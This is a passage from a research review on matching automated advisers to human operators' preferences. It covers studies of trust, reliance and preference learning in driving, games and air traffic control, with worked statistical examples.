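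Park and colleagues conclude that sharing a person's values doesn't earn an AI system permission to act for her. Their study can't show whether shared values help, because every adviser matched the participant in some way, leaving no unaligned adviser for comparison. The choices were also hypothetical. Participants didn't follow any advice or hand over a real task, so the results show which adviser people say they would use, not how much they would rely on it.

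### Making the same mistakes

Two equally accurate advisers can make different mistakes. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested whether people respond better to an adviser whose mistakes resemble human ones. They used three tasks: judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, and predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again.

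The researchers first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases without help, which showed where people tend to go wrong. For each task, they then created one adviser that made mistakes on the cases people found hardest, one that made them on the cases people found easiest, and one that made them at random. All three were equally accurate within each comparison. They were right either as often as the majority of people (60% to 76% of the time, depending on the task) or 84% of the time.

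Another 596 people each worked with one of these advisers. In each case, they made a prediction, saw the advice and then made a final prediction. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned the correct answer, so they could see what kind of mistakes the adviser made. In the other 25, they received no feedback but earned money for correct answers.

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Opposite errors |
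|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the advice beforehand | 74% | 56% | 43% |
| Agreed with the advice afterwards | 84% | 69% | 58% |
| Net increase in agreement | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| Switch rate | 43% | 31% | 26% |

The adviser with human-like errors had the highest acceptance rate, mainly because people already agreed with it before seeing its advice. People who disagreed with it were also the most likely to change their minds, but there were so few disagreements that it changed the fewest decisions overall. The adviser with opposite errors persuaded people about a quarter of the time, but it disagreed with them more than twice as often as the human-like adviser did, so its overall influence was greater (p < 0.001).

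Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people are more receptive to advisers that make human-like mistakes. However, the switch rates may differ partly because the advisers disagreed with different people. Suppose nine out of ten people think that the woman in a photograph is over 21. The adviser with human-like errors will usually agree with them and disagree only with the tenth person, who may be less sure of an unusual answer. The adviser with opposite errors is more likely to disagree with the nine, who may be harder to persuade. The switch rates could then differ even if people had the same opinion of both advisers.

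The researchers' statistical model accounted for people switching more on some questions than on others, but advisers could still give opposite answers to the same question. A cleaner test would let people watch advisers make different kinds of mistakes, then give everyone identical advice on new cases. Any difference in switching would then have to come from what people had learned about the adviser.

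The model also estimates separately how often people switched to right and wrong advice. When the advice was right and people had started out wrong, they switched about 47% of the time if the adviser made human-like errors and 36% if it made opposite errors. When the advice was wrong and people had started out right, they switched 34% and 12% of the time, respectively. People were much better at resisting the mistakes of the adviser with opposite errors, which is unsurprising because it made them on questions that most people could answer. Final accuracy was slightly higher with this adviser (p < 0.05), although people ignored much of its good advice.

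Participants rated the adviser with human-like errors as more useful, more accurate and more predictable than the one with opposite errors (p < 0.001 for each), even though the two were equally accurate. Most of the difference in perceived usefulness and accuracy came from low ratings of the adviser with opposite errors. The adviser with human-like errors wasn't rated significantly higher than the one with random errors on either measure, which suggests that strange mistakes lower people's opinion of an adviser more than familiar ones raise it.

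In this experiment, "human-like" meant similar to people in general. The researchers didn't match the adviser's errors to each user's, so the results don't show what would happen if a system made its own user's typical mistakes. The results also don't show that AI systems should look or sound human. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found no significant difference in reliance between AI advisers with a human-like appearance and those without.

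### Driving like the passenger

Designers of self-driving cars often assume that people want a car to drive as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a route themselves, then returned for a later session as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded steering so that students could recognise their own style only from how the car behaved in traffic. They scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

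On average, students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). But in each situation, between 80% and 93% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, and between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. One student watching a replay of their own driving said the car had left more room than they would have. The defensiveness of the style students preferred correlated closely with that of the style they thought was theirs (0.86), which correlated only loosely with how they had actually driven (0.40).

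Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students could also have decided which ride they liked best and then assumed that they drove like that. The ratings don't show which came first, because students judged how similar each ride was at about the same time as they said how much they liked it. The similarity ratings in the MAHALO experiment had the same problem.

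*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), a more elaborate simulator study of how people wanted a car to steer on a winding country road, came to a similar conclusion about preferences. Thirty-two drivers completed the study in a full car cabin on a moving platform, and another ten dropped out with motion sickness. The drivers first steered along the road themselves, supposedly to get to know it, while the researchers secretly recorded them. They then experienced four automated driving styles, in dry weather and in rain.

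| Automated style | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Ride comfort (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: gentle in curves, moved away from oncoming trucks | 3.95 | 8.40 |
| Kept to the centre of the lane | 3.89 | 7.92 |
| Replay of the driver's own steering | 3.55 | 7.06 |
| Sporty: fast, cut corners | 3.04 | 5.80 |

Drivers trusted the passive style more than their own (p = 0.009) and found it more comfortable (p < 0.001), but they preferred their own steering to the sporty style. Afterwards, 18% of drivers said they had clearly recognised the replay, 59% said they had noticed some similarity and 23% said they had noticed none.

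The replay may have scored badly because the driving wasn't very good. It copied a single trip the driver made in an unfamiliar simulator, including any wobbles and late corrections, while the other styles used consistent settings derived from real driving. A system that learned a driver's usual style and left out the mistakes might have scored better. The same problem could affect the air traffic control replays, in which controllers sometimes rejected their own solutions.

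Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier studies found that people preferred their own driving style, while others found the opposite. Preferences also changed with the situation. Drivers found the sporty style less comfortable in the rain, and in Basu's study the gap between students' own style and their preferred one varied by driving task. Both studies show that a record of someone's behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want from a machine, but because preferences varied, neither shows that everyone wants a cautious car.

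One reason may be that a driver who brakes late knows she is about to brake, but a passenger has to wait and see. Similarly, a controller who leaves small gaps between aircraft when she directs them herself might want larger gaps from software that carries out its own solutions. The replay experiments couldn't show this because controllers still approved nearly every solution themselves.

### Believing that the advice matches

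If people often misjudge whether a system resembles them, their belief in a match may have effects of its own. Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024) examined this belief in *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human–AI tasks*, using a version of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Sixty participants each answered three questions about what they would do in imaginary game situations. Their answers matched them to one of eight strategies, ranging from very aggressive to very defensive. Depending on their group, they then saw only that strategy, three similar strategies, three that included an opposing one, or all eight.

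Participants rated how well the suggestions captured their own strategy. Those who reported a closer match also found the system easier to use and more intelligent (p < 0.01 for both), and were more open in general to receiving varied strategies (p < 0.05). This openness fits Westin's suggestion that a system could start with familiar advice and gradually introduce better alternatives.

These are correlations, so they don't show that a closer match would make people think better of a system. Someone who enjoyed using it might have given it high ratings on every question, including the ones about alignment. The researchers varied which strategies people saw, but people who saw only their best-fitting strategy didn't report a significantly closer match than those who also saw opposing ones. With 60 people spread across four groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants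 also judged the strategies without having to play with them.

The researchers' preparatory tests suggest that people can easily feel that advice matches their preferences when it doesn't. In one small pilot, three participants saw a strategy that matched their answers and an opposing one in turn. On a seven-point alignment scale, they rated the matching strategy 6.33 on average and the opposing one 5.42. In another pilot, five participants saw both strategies side by side and rated the opposing one higher. In a later test, 15 participants had to explain their answers before seeing any suggestions, and they rated the matching strategy higher, by 5.18 to 3.93 (p < 0.05).

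The pilots were far too small to estimate how often this happens. Some participants' answers also didn't reflect how they usually played, so the questionnaire may have measured their preferences inaccurately. Either way, a high alignment rating for a single piece of advice is weak evidence that a system has identified someone's preferences. Researchers would learn more by checking whether that person gives lower ratings to advice meant for somebody else.

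### Which match does each claim need?

Which kind of match matters depends on the designer's goal, and so does the evidence that would show whether it works.

| Claim about alignment | What has to match | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators carry out more of the advice | The recommendation and what the operator would choose now | Record her choice just before the advice appears |
| Operators give the adviser more weight when they disagree with it | Its reasons or its past errors, since the recommendation doesn't match | Have different advisers give the same advice on the same cases |
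| Operators think better of the system | The system's behaviour and the operator's picture of her own | Vary the actual match and measure the perceived match separately |
| Operators let the system act for them | The system's actions and how the operator wants the job done for her | Offer real delegation, including to a system that doesn't match |
| Operators make better decisions with the system | Their goals, but preferably not their errors | Record which cases the operator and the system each get wrong |

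A system can satisfy one row of the table and fail another. Software that copies an operator's solutions may do well on the first row but badly on the last. An adviser that shares her goals but makes different mistakes could correct more of her errors, if she listens when it disagrees.

Researchers who compare only recommendations will also miss some differences. An operator and a system may explore a problem differently and still reach the same answer, or agree while traffic is quiet and then disagree once it becomes busy. To predict such disagreements, a designer would need to know what each is trying to achieve as well as what each has chosen so far.

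## How can a machine learn an operator's preferences, and does adopting them raise trust?

A machine can learn from an operator's past decisions in two main ways. With imitation learning, it learns to predict what she would do and then recommends that. This needs no theory about why she made her choices, but it copies her mistakes along with her preferences. With inverse reinforcement learning, the machine estimates what she is trying to achieve and looks for the best way to achieve it. It could then recommend something better than she would have chosen, but it needs a reasonably accurate model of how her goals lead to her choices.

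Researchers in Delft have used imitation to predict how people solve air traffic conflicts, but they didn't test whether people would accept the predictions as advice. Researchers at the University of Michigan used inverse reinforcement learning to learn people's goals in a search game. People trusted a robot more when it adopted their goals, but only if the robot would otherwise have relied on a poor guess about those goals.

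### Copying a controller's solutions

The replay experiments could personalise advice only for conflicts that a controller had already solved. In *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on pictures of traffic to predict solutions to new conflicts. Their 12 participants were university staff and students. The most experienced had taken a five-day air traffic control course, while others had only taken part in earlier experiments.

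Each participant directed simulated traffic in four 20-minute runs, with ten built-in conflicts per run. They could change an aircraft's heading or speed, or send it straight to its exit point. Whenever they gave a command, the software saved it with a picture of the Solution Space Diagram for that aircraft. The network had to predict the command from the picture.

The researchers labeled each command by type, direction and size. The type was heading, speed or straight to the exit. The direction was left or right for a turn, and faster or slower for a speed change. The size was a broad range, such as a turn of up to 10 degrees, 10 to 45 degrees, or more than 45 degrees. For each participant, they trained a separate network to predict each label.

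These were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect features such as edges and corners, then combine them into larger shapes. The final layer assigns a probability to each possible command. The penalty for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the participant's actual command. The penalty is 0.36 when p is 0.7 and 1.20 when p is 0.3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

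The networks learned from each participant's first three runs, and the researchers tested them on the fourth. Simple accuracy would have been a misleading score. If someone changes the heading in 95% of conflicts, a network that always predicts "heading" is 95% accurate without having learned when she does anything else. Van Rooijen and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which for two labels is:

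MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

If the labels are "left" and "right", TP and TN are the numbers of left and right turns that the network predicted correctly. FP is the number of right turns it predicted as left, and FN is the number of left turns it predicted as right. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. For example, if a participant turned 50 times in each direction, and the network predicted 44 of each correctly, the MCC would be (44 × 44 − 6 × 6) ÷ 2,500, or 0.76.

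The networks' average score was 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type, so they were better at predicting which way a participant would turn an aircraft than whether the participant would turn it at all.

### Did the networks learn anything personal?

For comparison, the researchers trained five general networks on random samples of everyone's solutions. The personal networks scored 0.08 higher on average (p = 0.02), which is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the gain across participants. In the example with 100 turns, this would mean four more correct predictions. One participant's networks scored 0.20 higher than the general ones, averaging 0.72 on that person's own solutions and 0.37 on other people's. For two of the 12 participants, the personal networks did no better than the general ones, or did worse.

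The general networks learned from the same number of examples as each personal network. This is a fair way to test whether people solve conflicts differently, and the results suggest that they do. But a designer could train a general network on everyone's data, about 12 times as many examples. The comparison didn't test whether such a network would perform better than the personal ones, and it might.

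The personal networks were more accurate for participants who were more consistent (r = 0.75, p = 0.005). For type and direction, van Rooijen and colleagues defined consistency as the share of a participant's commands that were of their most common kind. This measures how varied the commands were, which differs somewhat from whether the participant treated similar conflicts alike. Someone who always turned one kind of traffic left and another kind right would follow a strict rule but count as inconsistent. The correlation therefore shows that participants whose commands varied less were easier to predict, but it is weaker evidence of how well a system could learn a more complicated style.

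Some decisions were hard to predict because a few participants planned several steps ahead, for instance by briefly steering an aircraft toward a distant one to avoid another nearby. The network's input was a diagram of the current situation, with no record of earlier commands, so it could not detect such plans. In a follow-up thesis, *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, Kloosterman (2022) significantly improved the predictions with a revised network and showed that it could predict exact solutions instead of broad bands.

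### Working out what someone cares about

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which the player is a soldier who works with a robot to search a town for gunmen. Before she enters each building, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside, and the robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protects her but takes about 15 seconds to deploy. She has to stay healthy and finish quickly, and players differ in how they weigh these two goals.

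The robot represents her goals with a single number, w, which is the weight she puts on health. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weight she puts on time is 1 − w. The value of a decision to her is:

value = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost

The robot begins with a prior, which is its belief about w before it has seen her make any choices. Let b(w) be the probability it gives to each possible weight. After each of her choices, it updates this belief with Bayes' rule:

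new b(w) = P(choice | w) × b(w) ÷ total

Here P(choice | w) is the probability that a player with weight w would have made that choice. The total is the sum of P(choice | w) × b(w) over all possible weights, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update shifts probability toward weights that make her choice more likely, and the robot uses the average of the updated distribution as its estimate of her weight.

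To calculate P(choice | w), the robot needs a model of how she decides. Bhat and colleagues assume that she follows a recommendation with a probability equal to her trust, t, which also lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise she decides for herself, and chooses option a with probability:

q(a) = exp(κ × V(a)) ÷ [exp(κ × V(a)) + exp(κ × V(other))]

V(a) is the value she can expect from option a, and V(other) is the value she can expect from the alternative. The number κ (kappa) measures how reliably she picks the better option. At 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she almost always picks the better one. She can end up with the recommended option by following the advice or by choosing it herself, so:

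P(accepts a | w) = t + (1 − t) × q(a)

P(rejects a | w) = (1 − t) × (1 − q(a))

This example uses the health and time losses from a simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024). Meeting a gunman without the vehicle reduces health by 10 units, using the vehicle takes 10 units of time, and κ is 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a gunman, the player's trust is 0.5, and the robot assigns equal probability to her weight on health being 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

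If her weight is 0.7, using the vehicle has a value of −0.3 × 10, or −3. Going in without it has an expected value of −0.7 × 0.5 × 10, or −3.5. Putting these into the formula for q gives a 62% chance that she would use the vehicle when deciding for herself. If the robot advises against the vehicle and she sends it in anyway, P(choice | w) is 0.5 × 0.62, or 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.04 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.49 for a weight of 0.9. The total probability of her choice is the average of these three numbers, or 0.28. The new probability that her weight is 0.7 is therefore 0.31 × 0.33 ÷ 0.28, or about 37%.

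| Weight on health | Belief beforehand | Chance of using the vehicle when deciding for herself | Belief after she uses it against advice | Belief after she uses it on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 8% | 5% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 62% | 37% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 97% | 58% | 42% |
| Estimated weight | 0.70 | | 0.81 | 0.74 |

She sends in the vehicle in both cases, but the robot learns more when she does so against its advice, because when she follows the advice, she may just be trusting the robot. If her trust were 0.9, following the advice would raise the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.71. In this model, a robot that people trust learns little about them from their agreement. The same problem arises in measuring reliance.

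### Planning with trust in mind

The model also predicts how her trust will change. It represents trust with a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1 and has an average of α ÷ (α + β). A recommendation succeeds if the recommended option turns out at least as well for her as the alternative would have. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β, though these amounts differ between people. If α and β are both 5, her average trust is 0.50. A success that adds 1 to α would raise it to 0.55, while a failure that adds 2 to β would instead lower it to 0.42.

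The robot then chooses the recommendations with the highest expected reward over the rest of the mission, given how likely the player is to follow them. To do this, it uses a trust-aware Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which her trust is part of the current state.

This model equates trust with the probability of following advice without further thought, although trust and reliance were only loosely related in the studies described earlier. It also assumes that people judge advice by its outcome, so if the robot recommends the vehicle and the building is empty, the recommendation counts as a failure, even if the precaution was sensible. In their simulation, Bhat and colleagues found that an extremely cautious player could therefore lose trust in an equally cautious robot when gunmen were rare.

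The simulation also suggested that mismatched goals matter more when danger is more likely. When there was a 30% chance of a gunman in each building, trust usually stayed fairly high even if the player and the robot weighted their goals differently. At 70%, a cautious player paired with a risk-taking robot ended with much lower trust. These results follow partly from how the researchers built the simulated players, so they are predictions to test on real people.

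### Three robots, with and without a good prior

Bhat and colleagues tested three versions of the robot with students at the University of Michigan. One version assumed the player's weights matched its own. Another learned the player's weights and used them to predict her behaviour and trust, but kept its own weights when choosing recommendations. The third learned her weights and adopted them as its own.

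Each student played three missions, one with each robot, without knowing which robot it was. A mission had 40 buildings, and students rated their trust in the recommendations after each one. In one experiment, with 30 students, the robots began with a prior based on earlier players, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the other, with 24 students, the robots began with a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely.

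| Prior | Measure | Assumes shared weights | Learns weights but keeps its own | Adopts the player's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Uniform | Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Uniform | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Earlier players | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
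| Earlier players | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Earlier players | Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Earlier players | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

With the uniform prior, students trusted the robot that adopted their weights more than the one that assumed shared weights, by 0.23 or about 1.15 standard deviations (p < 0.001). They also followed 7.5 more of its recommendations, a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Based on the published F statistics, the type of robot accounted for 38% of the variation in average trust and 53% of the variation in recommendations followed, after removing overall differences between students. Students also felt they performed better with the adopting robot and found it less frustrating.

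Learning the students' weights without adopting them made almost no difference. The robot that did this could predict students' behaviour better than the one that assumed shared weights, but students seem to have cared mainly about what it recommended.

When the prior was based on earlier players, the type of robot accounted for only about 1% of the variation in trust and 3% of the variation in recommendations followed, and neither effect was significant. Students said they were less willing to rely on the robot that adopted their weights than on the one that assumed their weights matched its own (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that small adjustments may have made the behaviour of the robot that adopted students' weights seem less predictable.

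### The importance of a good default

The adopting robot did well with the uniform prior partly because the other two robots did badly. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an earlier report on the project, that they also used the uniform prior to set those robots' fixed weights. A uniform prior has an average of 0.5, so the two robots gave time and health equal weight, whereas most players put health first. The experiment therefore compared adapting to each person with starting from a default that suited few people.

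When the default came from earlier players, average trust in the robot that never adapted was 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the robot that adopted players' preferences after starting with a uniform prior. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments involved different students, but it implies that a sensible default for everyone may achieve much of what personalisation does. The earlier players also came from the same population as the new ones. As Bhat and colleagues point out, a good default would be harder to find for a more varied group, so personalisation could help more there.

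There is also less evidence for adaptation than the number of publications suggests. The simulation paper reports the same figures as the experiment with 24 students. The earlier report describes 12 engineering students who also trusted the adopting robot most, but the researchers were still collecting data, so those students may be among the 24. A separate study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is consistent with these results. People found a robot less trustworthy when it misjudged their attitude to risk, and their trust in it declined over time.

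### Why didn't the team perform better?

The researchers scored each team by combining the percentages of health and time remaining, weighted as the student had stated before the mission. With the uniform prior, teams with the adopting robot scored 5.7 points higher than those with the robot that assumed shared weights, a difference of only about a third of a standard deviation. With the prior from earlier players, they scored 5.6 points lower. Neither difference was significant, and the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a news release about the study, states that trust and team performance both improved, but the evidence supports an improvement only in how well students thought they had performed.

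Bhat and colleagues suggest that the robot's advice made little difference to performance because students could usually decide without it. The screen showed them the chance that a gunman was present and how long a search would take with and without the vehicle. The students seem to have made similar decisions with all three robots, and only the adopting robot learned to recommend the choices they would have made anyway.

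If so, the robot increased agreement by changing its own recommendations, much as the personalised adviser did in the earlier example of 100 cases. We can't tell from the students' agreement whether they relied on the robot more, because they didn't record a choice before seeing its advice. The experiment shows that people trust a robot more when it recommends what they want. To find out whether they use that trust well, researchers would need a task in which the robot has important information that the person lacks.

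### Learning from few choices

Both methods must learn from a limited number of decisions. Van Rooijen and colleagues' networks scored above 0.95 on the examples they had learned from but much lower on new ones, so they had partly memorised the training examples. Their scores also varied by more than 0.2 depending on which examples the researchers held back for checking. In MAHALO, 36 solutions per controller were too few to train personal networks, but 720 from a group were enough to train a shared one.

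The Michigan robot could learn a player's preferences within a 40-building mission because it assumed that players care only about health and time, which left one number to estimate. A controller may also care about workload, fuel, leaving room for other traffic and what a colleague in the next sector expects. The same method can handle more goals, but it then has to learn more weights, which generally takes more choices.

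A system can learn faster by choosing its questions well. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) proposes asking people for the comparisons of outcomes that would most reduce the system's uncertainty, so that each person needs fewer trials. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave a robot more useful demonstrations after it explained which task features its goals concerned, provided it also gave more weight to the more reliable ones.

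A system could also ask operators about their priorities, as Bhat and colleagues did before each mission. The answers would give the system a personal prior before the first decision. But the students in Basu and colleagues' driving study often misjudged their own driving style, so a designer should let the operator's later choices correct the initial answers.

### When preferences change

The Michigan robot applies Bayes' rule as if the player's weight never changes. It multiplies its prior by one probability for each choice, so her first choice can count as much as her latest. If she starts out cautious and takes more risks as time runs short, the robot's estimate will be an average that may suit neither period. The robot could discount older choices, but it would then have less data to learn from.

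Alternatively, the system could learn how the weights depend on the situation. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, did this with data from online participants. In simulation, trust and team performance were higher when the robot's weights changed with the situation than when they stayed constant. The researchers have yet to test this with people using the robot.

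Some choices change because the person is still learning what works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) examined mathematically what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. They first considered a learner whose average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks toward zero. The observer can eventually identify her best option, for instance by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values each option, because someone who has settled on a favourite gives little evidence about the others.

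An observer can learn more from a learner who keeps choosing somewhat at random, as in the formula for q. She picks slightly worse options often and much worse ones rarely, so an observer who knows how random her choices are can estimate the values from how often she picks each option. Van Rooijen and colleagues' networks copied consistent people more easily, but here inconsistent choices reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another.

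Knowing how an operator weighs costs matters when her favourite option isn't available. A controller who always turns one aircraft behind another shows that she prefers this, but not how many extra miles she would accept to do it. A system could learn this from a consistent person only by observing her in situations where the costs vary. In the search game, for example, a perfectly consistent player with a weight of 0.7 would start using the vehicle once the chance of a gunman reached about 43%, if both costs were 10 units.

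### Preference, habit or mistake?

A controller might turn aircraft to the right because she thinks it is safer, because her instructor did so, or because she has misjudged the traffic, and her decisions alone don't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supervised Reward Inference* that different combinations of goals and decision-making methods can produce identical behaviour, and that choosing the simplest combination doesn't reliably identify the person's real goals. A system therefore has to either assume something about how people make mistakes or learn about those mistakes from other data.

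The search game shows how a wrong assumption can distort the estimate. Suppose a player has a weight of 0.9 on health but chooses more erratically than the robot assumes, with a κ of 0.2 instead of 1. When she decides for herself and the chance of a gunman is 50%, she uses the vehicle 67% of the time. A robot that assumes a κ of 1 would estimate her weight at about 0.71, wrongly attributing her erratic choices to a weaker concern about health. Observing her choices at several levels of danger could help the robot tell the two apart, but only if the formula for q describes her mistakes correctly.

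How much such errors matter depends on their form. Schwarzer and colleagues cite work by Hong and colleagues showing that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a turn, even tiny errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred goals. By contrast, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that when a person acts as though their goal were slightly different from their real one, the inferred goals lead to results about as good as the person's own, apart from the usual error of learning from limited data. The system therefore does little additional harm, but it inherits the person's misunderstanding.

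Schwarzer and colleagues propose training a network to learn the connection between behaviour and goals directly. The network learns from many examples of behaviour with known goals, including behaviour that achieves them badly. It can then infer the goal of a new task from a few demonstrations. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were poor.

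To use this method in air traffic control, researchers could ask controllers to resolve traffic conflicts while pursuing a specified goal, such as minimising the detour. A network trained on their solutions could then estimate the goals behind their ordinary decisions. However, the method requires controllers to behave in the same way in the training tasks as in their ordinary work, and they may make different mistakes when they pursue a goal someone else has set.

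## How can a divergence between human and machine strategies be detected?

A controller and her software will sometimes solve the same conflict differently. Their strategies may differ, but she might also have chosen differently herself on another day, as many controllers did in the replay experiments. Mismatches are evidence of a strategy divergence only if they are systematic and larger than the operator's own inconsistency would produce.

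Once researchers have measured that inconsistency, they can look for a divergence by comparing the steps that a person and a program take, or by fitting the same mathematical model to both. They can also infer a person's plans while she works, or search a machine's design for situations in which it would not do what she expects.

### How often does the operator agree with herself?

Suppose a controller can solve each conflict in four ways, so a random recommendation would match her choice 25% of the time. Her software matches it 60% of the time. When she sees the same conflicts again, she repeats her earlier choice 75% of the time. The software therefore differs from her in 40% of conflicts, but she differs from herself in 25%. A simple correction takes both chance and her inconsistency into account:

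corrected match = (match − chance) ÷ (self-agreement − chance)

This gives (60 − 25) ÷ (75 − 25), or 70%. Once chance agreement is subtracted, the software agrees with her 70% as much as she agrees with herself.

However, software that never varies could match a controller's choices more than 75% of the time. A controller might turn an aircraft right nine times out of ten in a certain kind of conflict, and left otherwise. Two of her own choices would then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but software that always recommends a right turn would match her 90% of the time. The software agrees with her more often than she agrees with herself because its choice is fixed, while both of hers can vary.

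In the example with four solutions, suppose she has a favourite for each conflict but occasionally picks at random. Software that knew all her favourites would match her about 86% of the time. Guessing at random would match her 25% of the time, so a 60% match is only about 57% of the possible improvement over chance.

Researchers who compare people and machines with correlations can allow for the inconsistency of both, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations* and similar studies do. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) uses this formula:

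corrected correlation = r(machine, human) ÷ √[r(machine, machine) × r(human, human)]

The terms under the square root measure how consistently the person and the machine each answer the same questions on different occasions. If a person's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.64, even a perfectly consistent machine's answers can be expected to correlate with hers at no more than 0.8.

People are inconsistent enough for these corrections to matter. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared 200 people with AI simulations of them. Over two weeks, the people repeated their answers to 80% of general survey questions and 58% of personality questions, and their choices in 53% of economic games. When the researchers ran the simulations twice, the figures were at least 95%, 91% and 87%.

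Experts can be inconsistent too. Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues (2020), in *Man vs machine*, asked geoscientists to steer a simulated oil well through layers of rock that they couldn't see directly. The participants did three rounds of up to 14 decisions each, not knowing that the last two rounds had identical geology. An automated system drilled exactly the same well in both of those rounds. Of the 29 experts in the analysis, only two drilled wells that were less than half a metre apart on average. Some of the others may have changed their approach because of what they learned in the second round, so the difference may not all be random error.

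A machine can also differ from one operator without differing from operators in general. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested whether people and AI models made mistakes on the same items in a visual perception test. Two parties who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items even if their mistakes are unrelated. The study therefore used a measure called kappa, which is 0 when mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they coincide completely. Pairs of people averaged 0.49, but individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The models most like people scored between 0.54 and 0.59, so they resembled people about as much as people resembled each other. To find out whether a machine resembles a particular operator, researchers need repeated decisions from that operator.

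### Comparing the steps

Two people can reach the same answer by different methods. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) recorded how people put fruits in order of weight. Participants couldn't see the weights, but they could compare any two fruits on an on-screen balance. Each person's sequence of comparisons, or trace, showed their method, and the researchers checked it against the traces of 24 versions of sorting algorithms.

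In the researchers' worked example, a person sorts fruits with weights of 4, 6, 5, 2, 3 and 1 using nine comparisons. The researchers list every possible pair of fruits and note whether the person compared them and whether the program did. A chi-squared test then shows whether the two sets of comparisons overlap more than they would if unrelated. Here, the person and the program made the same nine comparisons.

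The researchers then check whether the shared comparisons came in a similar order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

The person and the program made nine comparisons in common, so n is 9. The person's third comparison was between the fruits weighing 3 and 1, which the program compared sixth. This moved three other comparisons by one place each. The squared differences total 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72 ÷ 720, or 0.9. This is high enough to count the person as using the program's method, merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them.

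The method can reveal when people change strategy. One group of 20 learned to combine two sorted rows of fruit before they practised sorting. Two of them used something like merge sort during practice, but nine did in the final test (p = 0.016). None had a background in programming.

Many traces resembled none of the 24 algorithms. In the final test, this was true of 20% to 36% of traces, depending on the group. The comparison can't show whether the participants who produced these traces used a method that wasn't on the list, switched between methods or had no consistent method.

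It can also make different strategies look alike. Anyone who sorts the fruits correctly without guessing must compare each one with the next heaviest, because no other comparison shows which of the two is heavier. Any complete trace would therefore include five of the nine comparisons in the example. Similarly, two controllers with different strategies will both look at the aircraft that are about to come too close. Researchers could allow for this by measuring how much traces overlap when the strategies are known to differ.

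Traces also record only visible steps. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants had a sorting method explicitly in mind. The problem is worse in air traffic control, where a controller might consider three solutions but give only one instruction.

### Comparing a person's settings with the machine's

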